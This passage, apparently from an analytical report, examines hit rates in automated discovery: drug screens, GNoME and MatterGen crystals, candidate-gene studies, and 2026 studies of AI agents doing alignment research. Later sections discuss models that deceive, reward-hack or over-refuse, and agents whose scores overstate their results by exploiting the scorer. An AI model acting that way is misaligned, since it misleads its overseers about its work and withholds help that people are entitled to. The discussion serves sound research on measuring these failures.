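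Checking with a second method doesn't always work this well. Another method caught at most 24 of the 39 and wrongly flagged 9 real binders. A third, which takes much more computing, caught 37 and flagged no real binders. On nine other proteins, for which the researchers used earlier results, the original filter flagged between 7% and 19% of the hits, including one potent molecule for each of three proteins. The filter also can't remove ordinary mistakes, and 38 of the 89 molecules that looked fine to both methods were inactive.

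### Crystals that are stable on paper

In the search for new materials, the first test is usually another calculation. GNoME, which Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), is the largest example. It generated some candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, and others by proposing chemical formulas and trying random arrangements of their atoms. A neural network predicted the energy of each candidate, and only the promising ones went on to a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. The results then became training data for the next version of the network.

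Over six rounds, the share of selected crystals calculated to be stable rose from less than 6% to more than 80%. For candidates that started as formulas, it rose from less than 3% to 33%. Merchant and colleagues put the figure for earlier work at about 1%. Most of this large gain came after the search began, as the network learned from GNoME's own results. Like Eve's screening, it is therefore better evidence for learning during a search than for prior knowledge.

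The number of stable crystals a screen finds depends on which materials they are compared with. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known materials. Only about 381,000 of them (17%) remained stable when they were also compared with one another.

The hit rate also measures only agreement with the calculation the network learned from, not how often a chemist could make the crystal. Merchant and colleagues found that other researchers had independently made 736 of the stable structures, so some of the predictions were right. But nobody has tried to make a random sample of the rest, so the share that could be made is unknown.

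Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) raised a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* They found scant evidence that any compound on GNoME's list was new, credible and useful all at once. Many were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements, which makes a practical use unlikely. They call a compound a material only once it has some function, and by that standard GNoME had proposed no new materials.

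This objection is compatible with GNoME's reported hit rate. The network may be excellent at finding crystals that are stable according to the calculation, and Cheetham and Seshadri thought the method promising. They disputed whether computed stability is enough to count as a discovery. Yield, as defined here, covers *useful* hypotheses, so a list of 381,000 stable crystals is weak evidence of yield until someone finds out how many have a use.

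More recently, researchers ran into the same difficulty even after making a sample in the laboratory. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, introduced MatterGen, a Microsoft system that proposes crystals with requested properties. They calculated that its crystals were more than twice as likely to be both new and stable as those of earlier generators. They also made one of the crystals, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and measured a stiffness within 20% of the value they had requested. But Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, identified the crystal as a disordered compound that chemists had reported in 1972 and that was in MatterGen's training data.

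Here the measured property was close to the prediction, so the hypothesis was roughly true, but it wasn't new. A-Lab's claims of novelty, since corrected, involved the same confusion between an ordered crystal modelled on a computer and a disordered one made in the lab. To catch such cases, a search has to compare its proposals with known compounds using a method that accounts for disorder.

### Candidate genes and genome-wide scans

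Geneticists can apply the same test to hypotheses with theoretical support and to all the others. People's DNA differs at millions of places, and researchers want to know which of these variants affect disease risk. When measuring each variant was expensive, they picked *candidate genes* on biological grounds. For depression, an obvious choice was the gene for a protein that transports serotonin, because serotonin was central to theories of depression.

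*The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that a 2013 search returned more than 1,500 articles on genetic associations with depression, and that researchers had tested almost 200 genes this way. They had combined results from several studies for 26 genes, and 7 showed a statistically significant association. Chance alone would produce one or two, so the theories seemed to be working.

A *genome-wide association study* uses brute force instead, comparing variants across the whole genome between people who have the disease and people who don't. The usual p-value threshold is 0.00000005, after a Bonferroni correction for about a million separate tests.

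Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, used the large samples from such studies to test the old candidate genes. They identified 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times for a link with depression. Their data covered 621,214 people, with between 62,138 and 443,264 in each analysis. They used several definitions of depression, including diagnosis, current severity and number of episodes. They also tested whether a variant mattered only for people who had experienced trauma or poverty, as some influential studies had claimed.

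For 16 of the genes, research had focused mostly on one variant. Border and colleagues tested these variants against a lenient significance threshold of about 0.003, which corrected for the 16 variants but not for the many ways of testing each one. Only one variant passed, and its effect was so small that detecting it reliably would take more than 100,000 people. Chance alone would produce about 0.4 passes on average. None of the roughly 500 tests for interactions with trauma or poverty passed, although chance would produce one or two passes.

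They then compared the 18 candidate genes as a set with all other genes and found that the candidates were no more strongly associated with any measure of depression. Choosing genes by theory had therefore worked no better than choosing them at random (an enrichment of about 1). The one possible exception was DRD2, a gene for a dopamine receptor, which was clearly associated with depression in one large sample but not in the other.

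The earlier combined analyses had not revealed this failure. Five of their seven significant genes were also on Border and colleagues' list of 16, and none of the five passed. Combining studies reduces chance errors, but it can't correct for unpublished negative studies. Border and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies of candidate genes and environments from 2000 to 2009, in which 96% of new findings were significant but only 27% of replication attempts were.

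The samples were also much too small, with a median of 345 participants per study in that review. The strongest variant in a 2018 genome-wide study of depression multiplies the odds of depression by only 1.044, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 34,100 people. A study with 345 participants would detect it about 6% of the time, while a variant with no effect would pass the conventional significance threshold 5% of the time. A positive result therefore multiplied the odds that a hypothesis was true by only about 1.2, so the published findings could be reliable only if the theories were already nearly right.

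The genome-wide threshold makes a positive result far more informative. Even if a real variant has only a 1% chance of passing, it is 200,000 times as likely to pass as a variant with no effect. If one variant in 10,000 is real, a variant that passes is still about 20 times as likely to be real as not. However, the threshold only works with huge samples, and a genome-wide scan of 345 people would almost certainly have found nothing.

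Border and colleagues also checked how well brute-force results replicate. They tested the 16 strongest independent signals from an earlier genome-wide study on separate participants, using the same threshold of about 0.003. Three passed, which would happen by chance about twice in 100,000 attempts. Border and colleagues had expected between two and seven to pass, because the effects are so small. On the same measure of depression, none of the 16 candidate variants passed.

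Supporters of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression poorly, often with short questionnaires. Border and colleagues simulated measurement errors and found that their study would almost certainly have detected effects that a study of 1,000 people would have a 50% chance of detecting, even if a coin toss had determined half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma. In their data, childhood trauma multiplied the odds of depression by about 1.7, so the questionnaires were good enough to detect a known cause.

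Border and colleagues acknowledge that the theories were reasonable when researchers proposed them. The theories failed partly because they assumed that a few common variants had large effects. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* describes the current view that the risk is spread across many places in the genome, each with a very small effect. If so, a theory that names one important variant can't be right, even if it correctly identifies a biological system that matters.

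Scans have since grown much larger. *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025) compared 688,808 people with depression and 4,364,225 without it. Of the 697 associations, 293 were new. The associations involved the targets of antidepressant drugs more often than expected, so some of the biology behind the old theories may have been relevant. But even with this many people, a genetic score built from the results explained at most 5.8% of the variation in people's risk.

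### Genetic evidence as a guide to drug targets

The results of these scans can serve as prior knowledge when a drug company chooses a protein to target and a disease to treat. If variants in the gene for a protein affect the risk of a disease, a drug that acts on the protein may affect the disease too. Only about 10% of the drug programmes that enter clinical trials end in an approved drug.

*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) examined 29,476 combinations of a drug target and a disease, and found genetic support for 2,166 of them, or 7.3%. Drug programmes with this support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first phase of trials to the market. If 10% of all programmes succeed and 7.3% have genetic support, then about 23% of programmes with support succeed, compared with about 9% of those without it. The advantage was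 greatest in the second and third phases, when trials test whether a drug works.

The advantage depended on the quality of the evidence. It was 3.7-fold for evidence from diseases with a known single-gene cause, where researchers can usually be sure which gene is responsible. Genome-wide scans often find a variant that lies near several genes, and the advantage was greater when researchers were more confident about which gene the variant affects. The size of a variant's effect on the disease made no clear difference. This favors brute force, because larger scans mostly find variants with smaller effects.

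These records are less selective than published hit rates because they include thousands of programmes that companies abandoned. But genetic support was not randomly assigned, and some fields of medicine have both more genetic evidence and higher success rates, perhaps because their diseases are easier to understand. Minikel and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at 1,147 targets that had reached trials and had genetic support for at least one disease. Drugs for the supported diseases had 82% higher odds of advancing to a later stage than drugs for the unsupported ones, so the advantage isn't only due to some proteins being easier to target.

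A drug's success might also lead to the genetic evidence, because, as *Human genetics as a model for target validation* points out, a successful drug may prompt geneticists to study its target. That is less of a concern for genome-wide scans, which test every gene whether or not anyone is interested in it. Reducing this bias is an advantage of brute force that is separate from the number of finds. An earlier analysis found that support from these scans alone was associated with a success rate 1.8 times as high.

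Most of the genetic support in the study was discovered only after the drug programmes had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* therefore says it is unclear how much a company would gain by choosing its targets on genetic grounds. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) tested whether earlier genetic evidence predicted later successes, and found that it did for single-gene diseases. This is the best evidence so far that the advantage doesn't depend on hindsight.

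A higher success rate in trials doesn't mean that most genetic associations lead to drugs. Minikel and colleagues counted the genes linked to type 2 diabetes that are targets of approved diabetes drugs:

| Source of the genetic evidence | Genes | Targets of approved drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Single-gene forms of diabetes | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Genome-wide scans before 2020 | 217 | 1 (0.46%) |
| Genome-wide scans since 2020 | 645 | 2 (0.31%) |

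The 2.6-fold advantage applies to targets that companies had already judged promising enough for clinical trials. A company that picked genes straight from a scan would be choosing from a different set, which includes many proteins that no existing type of drug can affect. The percentages are also low because companies have taken only about 1% of genetically supported gene-disease pairs into trials. Genetic support was almost as common among abandoned programmes (4.2%) as among those still in trials (4.8%), so companies don't yet seem to rely on it much. Results from those that do will take a long time, because when genetic evidence did motivate a drug programme, the first trial began on average 13 years after the association was discovered, and approval took 21 years.

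## Experiments that vary guidance in automated alignment research

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, becomes more difficult as systems grow more capable, because people find it harder to judge their work.

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic published two studies of *automated alignment researchers* (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments on their own. Both studies gave some agents more guidance than others and scored them all the same way, so the studies have comparison groups that most self-directing laboratories lack.

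### Vague directions in the weak-to-strong study

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had their agents work on *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a strong AI model learns from a weaker model's answers, some of which are wrong. The goal is for the strong model to end up much better than the weak one. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI more capable than they are. In the main experiment, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and the weak model was about an eighth the size of the strong one.

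The score is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR). Let $A_w$ be the accuracy of the weak teacher, $A_s$ the accuracy of the strong student when it learns from correct answers, and $A$ its accuracy when it learns from the teacher by the method under test. Then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A - A_w}{A_s - A_w}.$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and training on correct answers would bring the student to 80%, a method that brings the student to 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

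Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, scored 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The researchers only adjusted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scorer as often as they liked, which favors lucky results. The comparison therefore shows that agents can search this space well, but not how their ideas compare with new ideas from people.

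Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents each started from a different, deliberately vague research direction. One direction was to use tools for examining a model's internals, and another was to change the weight given to each training example. A second team of nine got no directions. Its agents soon settled on similar ideas, and its best score was almost three times the human baseline, or a little below 0.69. More than half of the improvement over the human baseline thus seems to have come without directions, and the directions added roughly another 0.3.

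The directions could have produced that 0.3 through the knowledge they contained or by keeping the agents apart. Agents that start in different places duplicate less of each other's work, even if the person who chose the places has no idea which is best. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have given a third team nine directions drawn at random from a long list, or given all nine agents the same good direction. They also ran only one team of each kind, and agents in a team share their findings, so the eighteen agents provide only two independent observations.

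*AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for managing research ideas, shows mathematically that broad coverage becomes more valuable when good directions are rare among many plausible ones. Weak-to-strong supervision may be such a case. All five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored above 0.6, but only one scored above 0.8. A team that settled early on one approach could therefore easily have picked a decent one and missed the best.

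### Workflows and ideas fixed in advance

While building the system, Wen and colleagues also tried stronger kinds of guidance, and these did worse. One was a fixed workflow, in which an agent had to propose ideas, write a plan, write code, run a quick check, train the model in full and analyse the results, in that order. Agents without a workflow often ran a small experiment first to test the assumption behind an idea, and trained a model in full only if the assumption held. The fixed workflow led agents to start full training too early.

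The other was a large pool of specific ideas written before the search began. Results were much worse than with vague directions because the pool contained too many variations on a few themes, and many ideas that sounded well founded did not work. An agent committed to such an idea kept spending computing time on it after poor early results.

These findings come from development logs, and the researchers did not test them at full scale. The result is evidence against committing to ideas in advance, but because Claude wrote the pool of ideas, it doesn't show that ideas from human experts would also have failed. It fits the general difference between constraints and rankings, since a fixed list limits what an agent can try, while a vague direction only affects where it starts.

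More structure may still help in other kinds of research. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) looks at agents that choose training data for AI models, where only an expensive and noisy training run can show whether a choice was good. It argues that such agents need better ways to turn earlier research into concrete actions and to compare results despite the noise. In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, each training run took less than two hours. By the break-even rule, guidance has to be better to be worth using when tests are that quick.

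Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for a lack of "research taste" (a sense of which ideas will work) by trying a very large number of ideas, which it calls brute force. This differs from brute-force search as this report uses the term, because even the team without directions had the knowledge Claude gained in training.

### Thirty runs with a human idea and thirty without

The second study tested human guidance more thoroughly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents train small AI models to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks), and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each kind, the agents tried to improve results on three to five public benchmarks and never saw one further benchmark.

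Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read what the others had found, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the result. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}.$$

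The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 7.5% on a third scores 30%. A method that makes no progress on the third scores zero, however well it does on the others. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on the unseen benchmark. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap on an audit of all ten failures. The released version of Opus, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

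For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. These researchers had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Chen's team carried out every idea, so the comparison doesn't depend on how promising an idea seemed beforehand. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

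However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each team of agents tried about 150 methods and only its best score counted. That score is partly luck, because the measurements are noisy. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison of agents and people. They add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

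The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human result they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. This compares the winners of long searches with typical first attempts. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether human ideas would help the agents. In 30 new runs, the agents started from one human idea each. Their instructions were to carry it out faithfully, then improve it, and to switch to another approach if that clearly worked better. Another 30 runs, on the same failures and models, started without one. Both groups reached similar scores.

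A smaller experiment on jailbreaks compared teams given no human idea, teams whose five agents all shared one idea, and teams whose five agents each got a different idea, with seven runs of each. The teams without human ideas finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error. Giving each agent a different idea made the early proposals more varied, but that effect disappeared after about 20 methods.

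This seems to conflict with the first study, where different starting points helped a great deal. The problems differ, which may be one reason. Researchers had already published effective remedies for many of the failures in the second study, so a team that settled on one approach early was likely to choose a good one. Weak-to-strong supervision had no such established remedy. The second study also used a newer model for its agents. And the first study ran only one team of each kind, so some of the large difference it found may be due to chance.

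Human ideas also cost money. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 per idea. Running the language model cost about $4 an hour per agent, or up to $960 for five agents working 48 hours, not counting the processors that trained the small models. A $1,200 idea would have to make a $960 run about 2.25 times as productive to pay for itself, but the experiment found no improvement.

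### Direction and knowledge

The agents had prior knowledge whether or not they were given a human idea, so the result is not evidence that they don't need it. Before every run, four other agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey. One covered general methods of safety training, another methods for the particular failure, a third its causes and measurement, and the last recent related work. Their entries were short instructions for reproducing a method, with the settings to use. Chen and colleagues point out that the two groups differed only in whether a human or an agent chose the direction.

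The agents relied heavily on published methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a method published in 2023. For power seeking, 95% used *preference optimisation*, which trains a model to favour one of two answers over the other. Agents in both groups also received a briefing that named the benchmarks and gave a hint for improving on each. All 60 runs were therefore theory-guided searches in the broad sense.

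In the deception experiments, the best human proposal was to train the model to answer a question the same way whether or not the user pressures it, using the model's own honest answers as examples. The agents' best method did the same, but also included pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement in the prompt was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting true ones. If experts and agents draw on the same papers, an expert's suggestion may add little that the agents wouldn't have found by themselves.

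A direct test of knowledge would take the literature away. Chen and colleagues did this in a small experiment on sycophancy, with one run for each condition:

| Web access | Literature survey | Agents share results | Gap closed after 150 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |

Without web access, removing the survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. This is the only direct evidence in the two studies that literature helps, and it is weak. The run with a survey but no web access scored 6.1 points higher than the run that had everything, a difference nearly as large as the 6.2 points the agents apparently lost when they could not share results. Chen and colleagues found that repeating a condition changed the score by more than the gaps between conditions, so they call the ordering only suggestive.

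Claude was trained on many of the same papers, so even the agents without a survey had some knowledge of the literature. The experiment compares agents that can look up the literature with agents that have to rely on what Claude learned in training. For theories written by GPT-4.1, being able to look up the literature made a large difference when the aim was novelty and almost none when it was accuracy. The sycophancy runs rewarded methods that worked, whether or not they were new.

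Chen and colleagues also tried requiring novelty in two further runs, where an AI judge rejected every proposal it didn't find surprising enough. On the benchmarks, the best method from each run did better than before for sycophancy and about as well for power seeking. In conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, these methods were much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. With only one run per behaviour, these results mainly show that agents can move away from the most popular methods in the literature without a large drop in their scores.

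### Restricting the kinds of method

Hard constraints made a much larger difference than human ideas did. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search three times with limits on the kinds of training methods agents could propose. The strictest limit allowed only *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

| Methods allowed | Best result |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public datasets | 6.0% |
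| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data, including the model's own answers | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training the model to match a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

A research team that believed only good training data mattered, and so let its agents vary nothing else, would have ended its search at about 5%. More searching would probably not have helped, since the run with free choice of data proposed more methods than any other and still had the lowest result. Adding one more mechanism raised the result to 18.7%.

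These are again single runs on one failure, but the gap between 4.5% and 26.4% is far larger than the gaps in the literature experiment. The runs also show why the 30 human ideas did so little harm. The agents could drop a human idea when something else worked better, so a bad idea wasted some of their time but didn't rule out any methods.

### Human direction in open-ended research

No independent team seems to have published a replication of either study by early December 2026. The closest experiment had a different result. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to create benchmarks for other research agents. A good benchmark had to be hard for current models and pass five quality checks, because the agent could otherwise make it hard simply by including impossible tasks. The table gives models' scores on one such benchmark, about whether authors' replies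 to peer reviewers resolve the reviewers' criticisms. Lower scores mean a harder benchmark.

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 (the model that wrote the benchmark) | Nemotron (not used in the search) | Claude Opus 5 (not used in the search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 43.5 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

One sentence of direction made little difference to two of the three models, while detailed direction made the benchmark much harder for all of them. But the detailed instructions came with a hand-picked collection of sources, so the experiment can't separate the effect of direction from that of knowledge. In its single run, the agent without direction chose its own subject, so the first row describes a different benchmark. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, detailed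 direction lowered Claude Opus 5's score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

Another part of the study separates direction from knowledge better. An agent building a benchmark of hidden programming errors had stopped making progress after five rounds. Li and colleagues then continued the run in two versions with the same subject and sources. In one, a human told the agent to set longer tasks, use complete program files and grade the repaired programs by how they behaved. Muse Spark's score fell to 64.2 in that version and to 88.1 in the other. However, the human had seen the earlier rounds, so this is evidence for giving advice *during* a search more than for prior knowledge.

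Human direction may have helped here because the task left so much open. In the alignment study by Chen and colleagues, people chose the failures, the benchmarks and the scoring rule before the agents began, so a suggested method could add little. An agent that has to design a benchmark must decide what is worth measuring, and no automatic score can show whether it has chosen well.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) tests agents on choosing the research idea itself. It gives them a paper's references and a research direction, and measures how well they arrive at the decisions the paper's authors made. In preliminary runs, slightly more specific directions could improve the ideas. This is partly to be expected, because a narrower direction leaves fewer wrong answers. Agreement with human authors also doesn't show that an idea is the best one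 available.

Agents may need help with judgement more than with ideas. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 for running the language model. The agents proposed directions very similar to the original researchers'. They then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and responded to criticism by adding caveats. The original researchers rejected both results. Starting with a human idea would probably not have prevented these problems, although the study had no comparison group of agents with human direction.

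### What theory can predict in alignment

What alignment researchers call theory is looser than the chemistry used in DENDRAL, which could rule out a structure with certainty. Some of it consists of general arguments. For example, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that if people train agents by approving or rejecting their work, the remaining errors will be those that people are least likely to notice. This is a reason to distrust some results, but researchers can't use it to predict which training method will reduce sycophancy.

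Other theories concern the mechanism behind a failure. The best human proposal on deception assumed that the model knows the right answer but that pressure from the user stops it from giving that answer. The proposal cited an experiment that copied the same model's internal activity from a neutral prompt into a prompt with pressure. The model then resisted the pressure 86% of the time, up from 49%. This theory led to a useful method, and the agents arrived at much the same one. But the theory doesn't predict how much of the gap the method will close or whether the method will damage other abilities.

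The proposal also avoided preference optimisation as a rule of thumb, because in one published case such training had reduced a model's refusals from 74% to 33%. This was a sensible precaution for a single attempt, but as a general rule it would have excluded 95% of what the agents proposed for power seeking. On jailbreaks and on *concealing uncertainty* (answering confidently without signalling doubt), the agents switched to preference optimisation after it produced better scores.

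The evidence that experts can predict results is weak. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. In the second study, on three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. The scoring rule makes this result look worse than it is, because a method must improve every benchmark to score above zero. Neither study asked experts to record predictions beforehand, so nobody can calculate how much better than chance their predictions were.

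Bowkis and colleagues give a reason such judgements may stay unreliable. They distinguish *crisp* tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from *fuzzy* ones, where they often can't. Choosing between research directions is fuzzy. In alignment, the outcome that matters is also hard to observe, because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers therefore use substitutes such as honesty tests. A theory that predicts the results of these tests well may still be wrong about the real outcome, and researchers would get little feedback to correct it.

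### Designing a decisive experiment

A better experiment would vary direction and knowledge separately. Half of the teams would get a literature survey. Within each half, some teams would start from directions chosen by experts, some from directions drawn at random from the same list, and some from none. If random directions helped as much as chosen ones, the benefit would come from spreading agents across different directions. If chosen directions helped only the teams without a survey, the experts would mainly be supplying what the literature already contains.

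Some teams should also get a survey with wrong conclusions, to measure how much harm a bad theory does and how quickly agents recover from it. None of the experiments above tested this, although it is the main risk of theory-guided search. To limit how much the agents can rely on what they remember from training, researchers could create a new failure in a model, one that the usual remedies don't fix. This would work like the benchmark with altered laws of physics.

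The experiment would need many more runs than most earlier experiments. Suppose that scores typically vary by nine percentage points between identical runs, about the difference that the literature survey seemed to make. Researchers would then need about 16 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of nine points. At up to $960 per run, each condition would cost up to about $15,000, plus the cost of training the small models. This is less than the first study spent on its nine agents.

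A simpler experiment could measure the value of expert judgement directly. Experts would rank 40 research directions before any agent started, and agents would then put the same effort into each one. If 10 of the 40 succeeded, including 5 of the experts' top 10, the top 10 would have succeeded at twice the overall rate, an enrichment of 2. Success would have to be measured by improvement on a test that no agent had optimised against, because experts might otherwise get credit for directions that merely exploit the scorer.

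## False results and degenerate hypotheses in automated alignment research

A score can mislead even when no agent exploits the scorer, because the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates how well that method works. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each team of agents tried about 150 training methods, and the method with the highest score won.

### The best of 150 noisy scores

Suppose 150 methods work equally well, and each method's score is its true value plus random noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest score will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value, even though the method that got it is no better than the others.

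The benchmarks in the study had about 200 test examples each on average. If a model truly gives good answers to 60% of such questions, its score on a random 200 of them typically varies by

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The best of 150 equally good methods would therefore score about 69%. Even if none of them had changed the model, the best would appear to have closed almost a quarter of the gap between 60% and a perfect score (9 of 40 points).

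The agents' overall score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method is less likely to score well by chance on all of them than on one. The average of three such benchmarks varies by about 2 points, so the winning method's average would be about 5 points too high, or 13% of the gap. That error would matter a lot for sycophancy, where the best method closed 26% of the gap, but little for reward hacking, where it closed 96%.

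In practice the error is often smaller, partly because some methods really are better than others. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the average amount by which the best of $K$ candidates seems better than it is:

$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

Here $e$ is the noise in each score, $s$ is the spread of the methods' true scores, and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (about 2.6 for $K = 150$). If the methods are equally good, $s$ is zero and the formula gives the 9 points calculated above. If $s$ is 10 points, the error falls to about 3 points, because a high score then usually belongs to a good method.

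The formula assumes fresh test examples for every decision, but most automated searches reuse the same ones. Hu and Tang measured the effect of this reuse by having language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better. The final score was higher than the accuracy on held-out data by 13 to 20 points with 16 test examples, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The alignment benchmarks are closer to the 256-example case.

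Reusing test examples also helps when comparing candidates, because an unusually easy set raises all their scores without favoring any of them. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found this in a program they built to choose machine-learning models automatically. The program picked the model with the best test score, which made the reported accuracy only 0.27 points too high, about a fifth of the error expected if the noise in each model's score were independent. This small bias still accounted for 4.8 percentage points of the program's win rate against its rivals, because many of the comparisons were close. Noise that differs between attempts, such as an AI judge's inconsistency, doesn't cancel out when candidates are compared.

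### Checks on the winning methods

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of about 150 scores biases the result upwards, and they ran several checks. The most direct check used the benchmark that the agents never saw. Selection can't explain why the top-scoring methods did well on it, because it played no part in choosing them.

For each failure, they picked whichever of the leading methods did best on the unseen benchmark, then ran two further checks on the chosen methods. The improvement persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also tested the methods with Petri, in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and another rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. The methods made the models safer for almost every failure and length of conversation.

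These checks are good evidence that the winning methods do something useful, but weaker evidence that they are better than the runners-up. Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked methods for two of the failures: deception and *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The table gives the average ratings, where lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
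|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The mid-ranked methods on the leaderboard achieved nearly all the improvement that the top-ranked ones did. On deception, the winner was no safer than the mid-ranked method. The top methods could have scored well by luck, or there could be a limit to how safe such small models can become, but four methods per failure are too few to tell. The deception method in the bottom row was a clear false positive, because it scored above zero but produced a model that was more deceptive in the audit than the untrained one.

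Optimising for a single benchmark produced much larger false positives. One team worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 2% on another, and made results on a third benchmark 12% worse. Chen and colleagues then ran three teams on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. All three made progress on their own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks they had not seen was within 3 points of zero.

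Testing these methods again on the same benchmark would not have exposed the problem, because they passed for a reason that had little to do with the effect the researchers wanted, as the clumping molecules did in the drug screens. Using several benchmarks in the main study therefore reduced noise and also excluded methods that worked on only one kind of test.

### Models that refuse too much

The simplest degenerate solution to jailbreaks is a model that refuses everything, which never helps with a harmful request but is useless. In the jailbreak experiment, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method whose model refused too many harmless requests. On two of the benchmarks, the rejected methods closed 80% and 95% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 29% and 43%, so without this check the search would have favoured the worse models.

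The same thing happened when twelve agents spent a week trying to correct ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6 on a scale where 100 is perfect. The highest-scoring rejected method reached 48.0, but its model refused more harmless requests than the original model did. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 failed the check for refusing harmless requests. The researchers had added this check in advance because they expected refusal to be the easiest way for a model to look safer.

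A test with too few questions can miss real damage to a model. In the main study, a separate test measured how well each model followed detailed instructions. Scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. Each method still passed, because with only 200 questions the test could reliably detect only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. The fall in all ten cases suggests that the methods did make the models worse at following instructions.

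### Transfer to other data and to production

The headline score of 0.97 in the first study, by Wen and colleagues, also comes from a long search on the same test data. The researchers tested two methods that the agents had found for judging chatbot replies on two new tasks, judging mathematical solutions and judging computer code. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on code because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgements, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics.

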